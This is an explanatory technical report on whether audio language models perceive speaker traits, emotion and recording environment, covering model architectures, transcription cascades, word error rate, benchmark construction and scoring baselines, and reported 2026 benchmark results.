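# Measuring whether audio language models hear speaker traits, emotion and recording environment

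## What a voice carries besides words, and how audio language models take it in

An audio language model is a language model that accepts recorded sound as input, alone or with written text, and answers in text or speech. Companies now run such models on live phone lines, where they move money, refill prescriptions and dispatch help, and on some of those calls the sound matters more than the wording. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, describes a caller who tells a debt collector, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." If the caller says this in a level voice, it is an offer, and the agent should take the payment. If the caller sobs the same words, the agent should switch to a hardship review, even though the transcript would be the same.

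The lexical content of a recording is the words that would appear in its transcript. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, call what the voice adds to those words the non-lexical channel. They give the example of emergency medical calls, where a caller's audible distress correlates with the patient's outcome and can help a dispatcher set priorities.

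### Who speaks, how, and where

Researchers divide this extra information in slightly different ways. *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "paralinguistics" for everything in speech other than the text, including the speaker's state of health. *SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of information, which are who is speaking, how they say it, and the surroundings.

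A voice carries information about the speaker's age, sex, accent and identity. These traits mostly stay the same throughout a recording, and listeners recognise them from pitch, pronunciation and timbre (the voice's tone quality). They can change which response is right. "Put fifty on the home side for tomorrow, usual account" is a routine bet from an adult, but British gambling rules require an age check if the speaker is a child. Ao and colleagues imagine an eight-year-old asking what artificial intelligence is and getting an answer about smart robots that help with puzzles. How far a system should treat people differently because of their voice is a separate question, and Mangla, for example, wrote no test items that depend on the speaker's gender.

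How someone speaks covers emotion, emphasis, intonation (the rise and fall of pitch), speaking rate, pauses and loudness. Some of these properties belong to the whole utterance and others to one spot in it. In the caller's sentence, stress on "today" hints that more money may come tomorrow, while stress on "I" hints that somebody else could pay more. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, base their classification on this difference. A question about the speaker's emotion concerns the whole recording, but to identify which word the speaker stressed, the model must find the right place and compare it with its neighbours. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models*, also separate properties that a listener perceives directly, such as pitch, loudness and rate, from those that need more interpretation, such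 as emotion or age.

The recording environment includes background noise, echo, other voices, and the microphone or telephone line. In one of Mangla's scenarios, a utility customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the room, so the agent must put the disconnection on hold. In another, a faint mayday can be heard beneath a ship's routine radio check. A telephone line seldom changes what anyone should do, but it removes high frequencies, which makes other cues harder to hear. Mangla applies the telephone effect equally to every version of a call so that it can never determine the right answer.

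A paralinguistic cue is information in the voice beyond the words, including who is speaking and how they speak. An acoustic cue is any audible property beyond the words, so the term also includes echo and traffic noise. A listener often needs one kind of information to interpret another, because a raised voice may mean anger or a noisy street, and slow speech may come from age, sadness or care.

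### From waveform to answer

Most current models combine an audio encoder trained in advance, a language model trained separately on text, and a connector between them, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. Developers then train some or all of these parts further on audio tasks.

The recording starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. Speech systems usually take 16,000 measurements per second, so a two-second recording of "I can do forty dollars today" has 32,000. Software then turns the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy each band of frequencies holds at each moment. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni uses 128 bands spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows human pitch perception. It computes them over a 25-millisecond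 window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time, so two seconds of speech give about 200 columns. A trained person can still see a good deal besides the words in a spectrogram. Pitch appears in the spacing of fine lines or pulses, loudness in the overall energy, echo as smearing after each sound, and a telephone line as an empty upper region.

The audio encoder then turns the spectrogram into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for the language model to read. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the encoder first shrinks the spectrogram sixteenfold in time, then passes it through layers of self-attention, which let the representation of each moment use information from other moments. Each output vector covers about 160 milliseconds, so the two-second sentence reaches the language model as 12 or 13 vectors.

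The connector, often called a projector, maps the encoder's output into the space of vectors that the language model uses for text. It can be very small. Ao and colleagues' connector has two linear layers (multiplications by a table of learned weights) and an averaging step that shortens the sequence further. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish this continuous route from a discrete one, in which the encoder replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed inventory of speech tokens, which the language model takes as input.

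The sound is now a series of vectors in the same sequence as the question. Each layer of the language model updates every vector using other vectors in the sequence, and after the last layer the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It generates the answer one piece at a time. If the product talks, another module turns the answer into speech. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Thinker writes the text and the Talker produces the speech.

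Some recent models leave the encoder out. Google's smaller Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, have one with 305 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Instead, the raw waveform is cut into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 samples, and a single linear projection turns each chunk into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The vector is six times as long as the chunk, so this step need not discard any information. All further processing happens in the language model's 48 layers. This makes the model convenient to study, according to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), because researchers can inspect the layers where sound is turned into language.

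| Two seconds of speech | Qwen3.5-Omni | Gemma-4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 32,000 samples | 32,000 samples |
| Spectrogram | about 200 columns of 128 bands | none |
| Audio encoder | separate, shortens 16-fold in time | none |
| Vectors reaching the language model | 12 or 13 | 50 |

An "encoder-free" model has no separate audio encoder, but its early layers can still act like one. Harwath and colleagues fed Gemma-4 12B the same speech alongside different texts and pictures and found that its first dozen layers represented the speech almost identically each time, as a separate encoder with no access to the texts or pictures would. Among other versions of the design, the Mel-LLM system in *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) gives the language model spectrogram frames after a light compression step, and Thinking Machines' Inkling also starts from spectral features.

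### The cascade

In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a text-only language model reads the transcript without receiving the audio. Ao and colleagues built one from Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, and a chat model with seven billion parameters. If an angry speaker says "Kids are talking by the door," the chat model receives only a neutral remark about some children. Bartelds and colleagues write that a cascade cannot act on the voice "by construction". Mangla counts any system that forwards a transcript to a text model for its decisions as a cascade, regardless of how the product is marketed or what its interface is called.

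In practice, transcripts keep very little besides the words. When Whisper transcribed Mangla's test calls, it left out all the added fillers and repetitions in the 150 calls whose cue lay in the delivery, the disfluency or the speaker. It also dropped 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 environmental sounds. The only cue that reliably affected the text was noise over a word, because Whisper then got the word wrong or omitted it. Designers of a cascade can add a written label to the transcript, such as "Emotion: Happy", but producing that label still requires processing the audio.

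For all that, a cascade is hard to beat on many questions. Peng and colleagues point out that the wording of "I am so happy" may be enough to answer a question about the speaker's emotion, in which case an audio language model that got the answer right may have done nothing a cascade could not do. Raw accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without some reference points:

- The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would reach, which depends on the number of options and on how evenly the correct answers fall among them.
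- The transcript baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when it gets the transcript instead of the recording.
- The recording gain is the accuracy that the original recording adds over a reference that keeps its words.

In a conflict item, the spoken words point to one answer and the voice to another, as when a sobbing caller insists that nothing is wrong.

### What word error rate measures

Speech recognition, the task of turning recorded speech into written words, has a standard score called word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript in whatever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

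$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the reference is the six-word sentence "I can do forty dollars today", the output "I can do fourteen dollars today" has one substitution, for a word error rate of 1/6, or about 17%. The output "I can do four tea dollars" has a substitution ("four" for "forty"), an insertion ("tea") and a deletion ("today"), for a rate of 50%. Insertions can raise the rate above 100%.

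Word error rate counts every wrong word equally. Writing "fourteen" for "forty" changes what the caller owes that day, but it counts as one error, the same as writing "dollar" for "dollars". Formatting differences also count as errors, so a recogniser that writes "$40" has made two errors against "forty dollars". In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore standardise both the transcript and the reference before scoring. On several datasets this cut the measured error rate by up to half, usually because of a quirk such as a stray space inside contractions. They warn that a standardiser developed alongside one recogniser may favour that recogniser's style.

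A perfect recogniser gets a word error rate of 0% on both versions of the debt call, the level voice and the sobbing one. If it had written the word "sobbing" before the sentence, the plain formula would have counted an insertion, for a rate of 17%. A low word error rate is therefore good evidence that a recogniser captured the words, even in difficult recordings, but not that it captured anything else. A recogniser that transcribes Scottish and Nigerian speakers equally well may be unable to tell which is which.

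### What transcription training rewards

The training objective for a recogniser has the same blind spot. In the form that Cui and colleagues write it, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASR}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\left(y_i^{*}\mid y_{<i}^{*}, M\right)$$

where $M$ is the spectrogram, $y_i^{*}$ is the $i$-th token of the correct transcript and $y_{<i}^{*}$ stands for the tokens before it. The level call and the sobbing call have different spectrograms and the same $y^{*}$. Say the model gives "forty" a probability of 0.9 on the level recording and 0.5 on the sobbing one. The loss on that token is 0.11 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and the training signal pushes the model to treat the sobbing recording more like the level one. Repeat this over many speakers, rooms and moods and the reward goes to whatever internal representation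 makes the differences between them stop mattering. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits Whisper's robustness to noise, accents and speaking styles to its 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. Robustness here means that the same words come out regardless.

An encoder can still keep information about the voice, because the formula doesn't penalise it for keeping what the later stages ignore. Some of that information helps, since knowing a speaker's accent makes the vowels easier to decode. A little prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) also survives in punctuation. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on raw transcripts, including question marks and exclamation points, and a question mark sometimes depends on a rising pitch. Many web transcripts also name the person talking, and early Whisper models learned to guess names, nearly always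 wrongly. Radford and colleagues stopped this with a short round of further training on transcripts without such labels, which is sensible for a recogniser.

This matters for audio language models because many of their encoders derive from speech recognisers. Ao and colleagues used Whisper's encoder as the front end of their speech model. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model whose encoder also descends from Whisper and stays frozen throughout training, so the rest of the system can use only the information that encoder passes on. Qwen Team trained Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder from scratch, but on 40 million hours of audio paired with text that another speech recogniser had generated. Dropping the encoder, as in Gemma-4 12B, removes this link to speech recognition, but the model still has to learn from its training data to attend to the voice.

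Researchers have to measure how much information about a voice is lost when a model is trained to transcribe. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, argued that a good recogniser should learn to ignore differences between speakers, and found that those differences faded through the layers of two networks. However, *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that speaking style remains easy to read in the late encoder layers of four audio language models, and that the models underuse it in their answers. Researchers test for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in a model's internal vectors. Peng and colleagues use the term "utilization gap" for the difference between what a probe can read from these vectors and what the model answers correctly.

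## How a multiple-choice listening test is built and scored

To find a utilization gap, Peng and colleagues needed a measure of what a model answers correctly, and researchers mostly get that measure from multiple-choice questions. An item consists of a recording, a written question, a list of options and a key, which is the option that counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MMSU*, a benchmark for spoken language, give an example in which a speaker says, "I wonder what this is about." The question is which situation most likely happened, judging by the emotion in the voice. The options are:

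- A. stepping around vomit on the sidewalk
- B. getting a doctor's message about urgent test results
- C. yelling at a coworker who forwarded a mysterious email
- D. finding a pile of birthday messages from loved ones

The words of the sentence fit all four scenarios. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sentence and four emotion labels, and asked it to write one short scenario per emotion as the answer options. The correct answer is the scenario that matches the recording's emotion label (B if the label is fear), so if a recording is mislabeled, its answer key is wrong.

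People then check the items. For MMSU, ten annotators worked in five pairs, each with a batch of 1,000 items, and an item passed only if both members of the pair approved it. The team reshuffled the items among the pairs and repeated the review until nobody objected, which took two or three rounds. *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering speech, music and other sounds, started with about 11,000 annotated items. Experts removed about 800, then about 200 more after GPT-4 had written extra options, because some options were misleading or too similar, or the key was wrong.

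For *MMAU-Pro*, a harder successor to that benchmark, Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) had experts write the wrong options by hand. To test whether a language model's phrasing changes the scores, they also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions while keeping the recordings the same. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 41.3% for Phi4-MM, a Microsoft model, and from 43.4% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Kumar and colleagues think the rewritten questions contained hints that had nothing to do with the sound. The new questions may also have been clearer, but in either case a few points of a score can depend on who wrote the question.

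### Where the correct answer comes from

The correct answer to a paralinguistic question must come from a source outside the model being tested. Benchmark builders use existing speech corpora, synthetic voices, or software that changes one property of a recording.

The obvious source for questions about who is speaking is a corpus with speaker records, such as VCTK, in which 110 English speakers with various accents each read about 400 sentences. The records identify speakers about as reliably as possible, but they are less reliable for accent because they describe the person rather than how the person sounds. *AudioBench* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) took accent labels from the metadata of VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity recordings, and asked models for the speaker's likely origin. A celebrity listed as Indian who left India at the age of three may not have an Indian accent.

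Many emotion tests use recordings of actors. In CREMA-D, actors read fixed, neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions, so a model can't infer the emotion from the words. The corpus records which emotion the actor was trying to express, but it is uncertain whether the actor succeeded and whether people sound like that when they really feel the emotion. IEMOCAP contains dialogues between five pairs of speakers, and MELD contains about 13,000 utterances from the television series *Friends*. People labelled the emotions in these two corpora afterwards. Both corpora include video, so a label may be based on a facial expression that an audio model never receives. Their dialogue also contains many emotional words, which a model could use to guess the answer.

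A test builder who uses synthetic speech can choose both the words and the delivery. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write short dialogues and kept 1,137 neutral lines that three of the researchers all approved. The researchers then generated speech for most of these lines in three versions, one with the target vocal cue, one with a different cue and one neutral. Because the words are the same in each version, any difference between the right answers must come from the voice. However, a speech generator may not produce the cue requested, such as tiredness. The researchers therefore made the clips with such cues one at a time and checked each, sometimes after dozens of attempts. For hoarseness, they cloned the voices of naturally hoarse YouTube presenters. Because models might react differently to synthetic speech than to human speech, two voice actors re-recorded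 491 of the lines.

Signal processing gives the most certain answer key. If software doubles every number in a waveform, the recording becomes about 6 decibels louder, while the words, the speaker and the melody of the sentence stay the same. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 12 physical properties, including pitch, loudness, duration and echo. In half of its 2,400 items, the model receives two four-second clips separated by half a second of silence and must compare them, for example by choosing the louder one. The researchers made the differences much larger than the smallest ones people can notice, and experts confirmed this by listening to every item. Wrong answers therefore can't be explained by differences too small for people to hear.

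Unlike processed clips, real voices rarely change in only one way at a time. People who shout also raise their pitch and tense their voice, so a model that finds the louder of two clips may still miss a shout. Failing a processed item is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that can't tell which clip is louder lacks one of the most basic cues to shouting.

### The broad benchmarks

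Most published scores come from a few large collections, which differ a lot in design.

| Benchmark | Size | What it covers | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 10,000 questions | 27 skills in speech, music and other sounds | multiple choice |
| MMSU | 5,000 questions | 47 tasks, all on speech | multiple choice, usually four options |
| MMAU-Pro | 5,305 questions | 49 skills, with recordings of up to ten minutes | 4,593 multiple choice with up to ten options, the rest open-ended or instruction-following |
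| MMAR | 1,000 questions | reasoning about speech, music, other sounds and mixtures | mainly multiple choice |
| AIR-Bench | about 19,000 questions | mostly basic recognition in speech, music and other sounds | multiple choice and open-ended |
| AudioBench | over 100,000 samples | 8 tasks from 26 datasets | free text |
| Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 | 180 tasks | speech, music and other sounds | varies with the task |

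In most of these tests, only a minority of questions cover paralinguistic cues. Only 96 questions in MMAU-Pro, less than 2% of the total, test prosody in a voice conversation. In MMSU, 1,345 questions, or 27%, are labelled "paralinguistics", but this label is a poor guide to what they test. Accent questions count as phonology and background-scene questions as semantics. The task list also puts emotion under "speaker traits" and gender under "speaking style", although Wang and colleagues define the two categories the other way round. Scores on the individual emotion tasks are therefore a better measure of how well a model hears emotion than the category average.

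The items also vary in how many steps they need. In one type from MMAU, the model hears a conversation and must say which speakers showed an "emotion flip", a change from one emotion to another. The options are both speakers, the first, the second and neither. The model has to separate the two voices, follow each person's emotion from turn to turn and compare the start with the end. If it answers wrongly, the score doesn't show which step failed. It can also answer correctly from the words alone, for instance if a speaker starts with thanks and ends with insults.

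A benchmark with many questions can still have few per skill, which makes its scores on individual skills imprecise. MMAU has a 1,000-question subset called test-mini, which Sakshi and colleagues intended for tuning a model's settings, but researchers also report final results on it, as in *AudioRSI* (2026). If spread evenly over 27 skills, those questions would come to about 37 per skill, and a score of 50% on one skill would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. MMSU has roughly 100 questions per task, which narrows the margin to about 10 points, so a five-point gap between two models on its emotion recognition task may be due to chance.

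### From the model's output to a score

An audio language model answers in text, so a program has to work out which option the text means. Sakshi and colleagues used pattern-matching rules to find the answer in the output and then compared it with the options. Kumar and colleagues used a separate model to turn the output and every option into vectors, then picked the option whose vector was most similar to the output's. This method can handle an answer in the model's own words, but it also assigns an option to a refusal or to rambling, which can then earn a point by luck. AudioBench has no options for most tasks, so Wang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade each free-text answer against a reference answer.

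A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, which can make a model look deaf when it is only cautious. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio tended to decline questions about a speaker's gender or identity, perhaps because of company policy. In a sample of 300 of its errors on MMSU, 14.7% were refusals. Sun and colleagues also count an answer with no valid option as wrong, but they publish the share of such answers separately as an abstention rate. If a model abstains on a share $r$ of the items and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

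$$\text{accuracy} = (1-r)\,a$$

If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses 30% of two-option questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly scores 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Readers need both the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions to tell whether a low score comes from refusals or wrong answers.

Malformed answers have the same effect. One model in the MMSU study answered E when the choices were A to D. On MMAU's test-mini, an early model called Pengi scored 3.4%, although random guessing gets 26%. Poor hearing can't explain a score that low, because a model that heard nothing could still guess. When a score falls far below chance, the answer format is the first thing to check.

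The order of the options also matters, because some models tend to choose options in certain positions. Wang and colleagues randomised the order in MMSU and balanced the position of the correct answer across the whole test. Sakshi and colleagues put each question to the model five times with the options in a new order and kept its most frequent choice. This removes much of the position bias, but it can also raise the score. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of getting a two-option question right on each independent try, the majority of five tries will be right 68% of the time. Sakshi and colleagues also tried several prompts and reported the best result, so an MMAU score obtained this way isn't directly comparable with one from a single try.

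The last step is to average the results. Sakshi and colleagues give every question equal weight, so tasks with more questions count for more. Peng and colleagues average within each task first and then give every task equal weight. The two methods can produce very different scores. AudioBench has about 4,800 VoxCeleb recordings for gender and about 1,000 IEMOCAP recordings for emotion. If a model scored 95% on the first set and 40% on the second, the average over recordings would be 85.5%, and the average over tasks would be 67.5%. The first average would mostly reflect the model's ability to recognise gender. However, an average over tasks gives a task with few questions and a noisy score as much weight as a large one.

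### What a model could score by guessing

The uniform baseline is the simplest of several ways to calculate the chance level. It is the accuracy expected from picking each option with equal probability. With $k$ options it is $1/k$, or 50% for a two-option gender question and 25% for four emotions. The baseline therefore varies within a benchmark whose questions have different numbers of options. MMAU-Pro has questions with up to ten options, but its overall random-choice accuracy is 23.4%, which suggests that most of its questions have about four.

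Adding answer options lowers the score expected from random guessing, but it doesn't necessarily reduce a model's lead over that score. Kumar and colleagues gave 177 questions to two models with three options and then with ten. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 37.8% for Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, and from 43.5% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Chance accuracy fell further, from 33.3% to 10%, so Audio Flamingo 3's lead over chance grew from 18 to 28 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-Omni's grew from 10 to 29. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the longer list is harder, which is true of the raw scores. A lower score on a ten-option test can still be better evidence of hearing, because less of it can come from lucky guesses.

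The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common correct answer. In a test where 40% of the recordings are neutral, a program that ignores the sound and answers "neutral" every time scores 40%. Unbalanced labels are common in natural speech because people rarely speak with strong emotions such as fury or terror.

Real models usually fall between these two kinds of guessing. They give some answers more often than others without always giving the same one. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, therefore use a prediction-marginal baseline, and they report it beside every model's score in LISTEN, their test of emotion recognition. It is the accuracy expected from a guesser who gives each answer as often as the model does, but without regard to the recording:

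$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that name class $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of recordings whose true label is class $i$. Each product is the probability that the guesser names class $i$ and is right.

In an example test with four emotions, 40% of the recordings are neutral and 20% each are happy, sad and angry. A model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and divides its other answers among the remaining three emotions. If it did this without listening, it would be right on $0.8 \times 0.4 = 32\%$ of the recordings by answering "neutral" and on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ by answering something else, so the baseline is 36%. The split among the other three answers doesn't affect the baseline because those emotions are equally common.

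| Reference for this test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 25% |
| Prediction-marginal baseline | 36% |
| Majority baseline | 40% |
| Best possible score with 80% "neutral" answers | 60% |

Now suppose the model scores 38%. This is only 2 points above the prediction-marginal baseline, though its 13-point lead over the uniform baseline would suggest that it hears a good deal. It would have scored higher, at 40%, by answering "neutral" every time. With 1,000 recordings, the standard error of a 38% score is about 1.5 points, so even the 2-point gain could be luck. A model that answers "neutral" this often can score at most 60%, by getting all the neutral recordings right (40%) and making all its other answers correct (20%). The model has gained 2 of the 24 points between the prediction-marginal baseline and that limit.

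The same sum is the chance term in Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. Here it is $(0.38-0.36)/(1-0.36)$, or about 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The prediction-marginal baseline changes with the model. A model that recognised every emotion correctly would answer "neutral" 40% of the time, and its baseline would be $0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 28\%$. Chen and colleagues call this the optimal random baseline, because the model gives each answer as often as that label occurs. Always answering "neutral" would still score 40%, so a careful report also includes this majority baseline. A model could beat both baselines by using either the voice or the words, so researchers also need the transcript baseline.

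### Labels on which listeners disagree

Scores also have an upper limit, because people often disagree about the emotion in a voice, especially if the words don't help. In the 2014 paper introducing CREMA-D, Cao, Cooper and colleagues reported that listeners who heard only the sound picked the emotion the actor had intended 40.9% of the time. Guessing among the six emotions would have given about 17%. If the answer key is the emotion the actor was told to express, a model that scores 45% on these recordings does better than a typical listener, although the same score would be poor on a gender test.

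A corpus can use the listeners' majority vote as the key instead, which replaces the question of what the actor intended with the question of what people heard. Some uncertainty remains because the panels are small. Suppose that 60% of all listeners hear a certain clip as sad and 40% hear it as neutral, and that three of them vote on the label. The vote comes out as "sad" with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

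A model that always chooses the more common interpretation will match the key on 64.8% of disputed clips, and no model can do better from the sound alone. If 30% of clips are disputed and everyone agrees on the rest, the highest expected score on the whole test is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.648$, or about 89%. A single listener from the same population matches the key on 53% of the disputed clips and scores about 86% overall. A model can therefore score a few points higher than an individual listener by predicting the vote, without hearing anything that people miss.

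The choice of options also affects the ceiling. The labels in IEMOCAP include both "happy" and "excited", and both "angry" and "frustrated". A listener who clearly hears irritation can still pick the wrong one of the last two. Zhou and colleagues used a rule for choosing options that avoids such pairs. For example, "happy" and "laughing" never appear as options for the same question.

Benchmarks usually include a human reference score to help show whether the items have recognisable answers. Wang and colleagues had 15 students answer 1,000 questions from MMSU, and they got 89.7% right overall and 92.9% on the paralinguistic perception questions. Sakshi and colleagues tested eight students on MMAU and reported a score of 82.2%. The high scores on MMSU are compatible with the low one on CREMA-D because MMSU also covers easier cues, such as gender and loudness, and because reviewers had removed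 or rewritten ambiguous items. This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy but leaves fewer of the faint and mixed emotions that a phone agent would encounter.

Models can also score higher than people. The students made mistakes because they lost concentration or couldn't understand a recording in French. On the voice questions in MMAU-Pro, people scored 68.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash already scored slightly higher in 2025. Those questions mix age, emotion and urgency with spoken science problems and general knowledge, so a person may have heard the voice correctly but got the physics wrong.

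## What models score, and how much of the score comes from the words

By late 2026 the best audio language models scored as high as the students who took MMAU and were within five points of those who took MMSU. In November Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-Jev, a pair of models that make quick decisions about recordings. According to their technical report, *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), the larger model answers 82.38% of MMSU and 79.23% of the full MMAU correctly.

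Earlier models lost points by refusing questions or naming options that weren't on the list. Qwen-Audio-Jev can't do either because, instead of writing an answer, it assigns a probability to each listed option in a single pass and picks the most probable. The position of the correct answer hardly affects its accuracy. Alibaba's researchers put each MMSU question to the model once for every rotation of its options, and average accuracy was 82.23%, almost the same as with the original order.

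Other total scores from 2026 are similar. The Qwen Team tested Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus alongside Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives October scores for a related Alibaba model.

| System | Reported | MMSU (%) | MMAU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | April 2026 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR-Flash-Next | October 2026 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
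| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Jev | November 2026 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Jev-Tiny | November 2026 | 66.6 | 71.8 |
| Students | with each benchmark | 89.7 | 82.2 |

The top four scores are too close to rank with confidence. A score near 80% on MMAU's 1,000-question subset has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, and on MMSU's 5,000 questions the margin is about one point. The highest MMSU score in these reports is 85.3%, from one of three rival systems in the October comparison.

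Published MMAU-Pro totals are lower, and most are now out of date. In the comparison in *AudioRSI*, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads with 59.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio has 52.5%, both 2025 results. AudioRSI itself, an open seven-billion-parameter model from October 2026, scored 55.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.4% on the speech questions but only 21.2% on questions about several recordings at once, so a low total on this benchmark needn't mean that a model hears a single voice poorly.

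Models have also outscored people on some tests. *RAIL* (2026) is a benchmark built on a psychological theory of mental abilities. On the part that people also took, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.8 and people averaged 63.3. That average includes reasoning and memory, and Gemini scored 61.0 on the auditory part alone. People still scored higher on phonetic coding, the ability to pick apart the sounds inside words, with 54.2 against 38.9 for the best model.

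### What goes into a total

A total near the human score isn't good evidence of hearing, because many of the questions don't depend on the sound. Peng and colleagues sorted the tasks in six benchmarks by the evidence needed to answer them, and judged that the transcript usually suffices for 21 of MMSU's 47 tasks, including summarising long speech, explaining puns and choosing a continuation. If a model scored 95% on those tasks, a total of 82.4% would mean an average of about 72% on the other 26, since the tasks are of roughly equal size.

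MMAU contains even less about the voice. Only a third of its 1,000-question subset concerns speech, and Peng and colleagues class seven of the ten speech tasks as lexical. One of the seven is "Dissonant Emotion Interpretation", although its name suggests a test of tone. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from 2025, answered every item in it correctly.

Alibaba has not published an MMSU breakdown by task for Qwen-Audio-Jev, but the model's other results show how much its accuracy can vary between tasks. It recognised the speaker's gender in 98.9% of recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and chose the right age group in 67.5% of recordings from an Icelandic corpus. On MELD, the emotion test with dialogue from *Friends*, it scored 56.85%. Its macro-F1, which weights every emotion equally, however rare, was 38.84%, so it did much worse on some emotions than on others.

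Comparing the smaller model, Jev-Tiny, with the larger one gives a rough idea of which ability the MMSU total measures. Jev-Tiny's language model has 0.8 billion parameters, compared with about 35 billion in the larger model. Jev-Tiny scores 15.8 points lower on MMSU, but only 0.3 points lower on the gender test and 2.9 points lower on MELD. On MINDS-14, which tests whether a model can work out what a caller wants, it scores 36.5 points lower. Jev-Tiny also has a smaller audio encoder, and its accuracy on age is 12 points lower, so the smaller language model can't explain all the differences. Still, the largest losses are on tasks that depend on understanding language.

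*MuLA-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark of long recordings in several languages, reports separate scores for questions that depend on meaning and questions that depend on sound.

| Model | All questions (%) | Semantic evidence (%) | Acoustic evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.4 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 72.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 60.9 | 66.8 | 42.1 |
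| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 46.6 | 52.5 | 27.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus have nearly the same total score, but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 15 points higher on the acoustic questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 5 points higher on the questions about meaning. The totals are close because about 76% of the questions test meaning, a share calculated from the scores. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scores more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the acoustic questions, but still 24 points lower on them than on the questions about meaning. The acoustic questions cover any audible evidence, so they don't isolate the speaker's voice.

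### How far a transcript gets

Testing a system on the words alone is a direct way to find out how much of a score comes from them. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation led by researchers at Stanford University, compared 14 audio language models with three cascades, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to OpenAI's text model GPT-4o. It covered ten aspects, including reasoning, emotion detection, fairness and safety. The best cascade, which used GPT-4o-mini Transcribe as its recogniser, ranked sixth of the 17 systems and beat nine of the audio language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, although it led on only five of the ten aspects.

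The researchers give two reasons why the cascades scored well. The separate recognisers transcribed better than the audio language models and coped better with noise, and text is an adequate stand-in for the sound in most of the tasks. The choice of aspects also helped. Three of the ten (fairness, robustness and multilinguality) use some form of word error rate, which dedicated recognisers are built to minimise. In the bias test, a male or female voice says "I need to backspace that error", and the system must say whether the speaker is more likely a programmer or a typist. The right answer is "unclear". The language model in a cascade receives only the transcript, so it can't base a stereotype on the voice. The cascades did badly on non-speech tasks such as identifying music.

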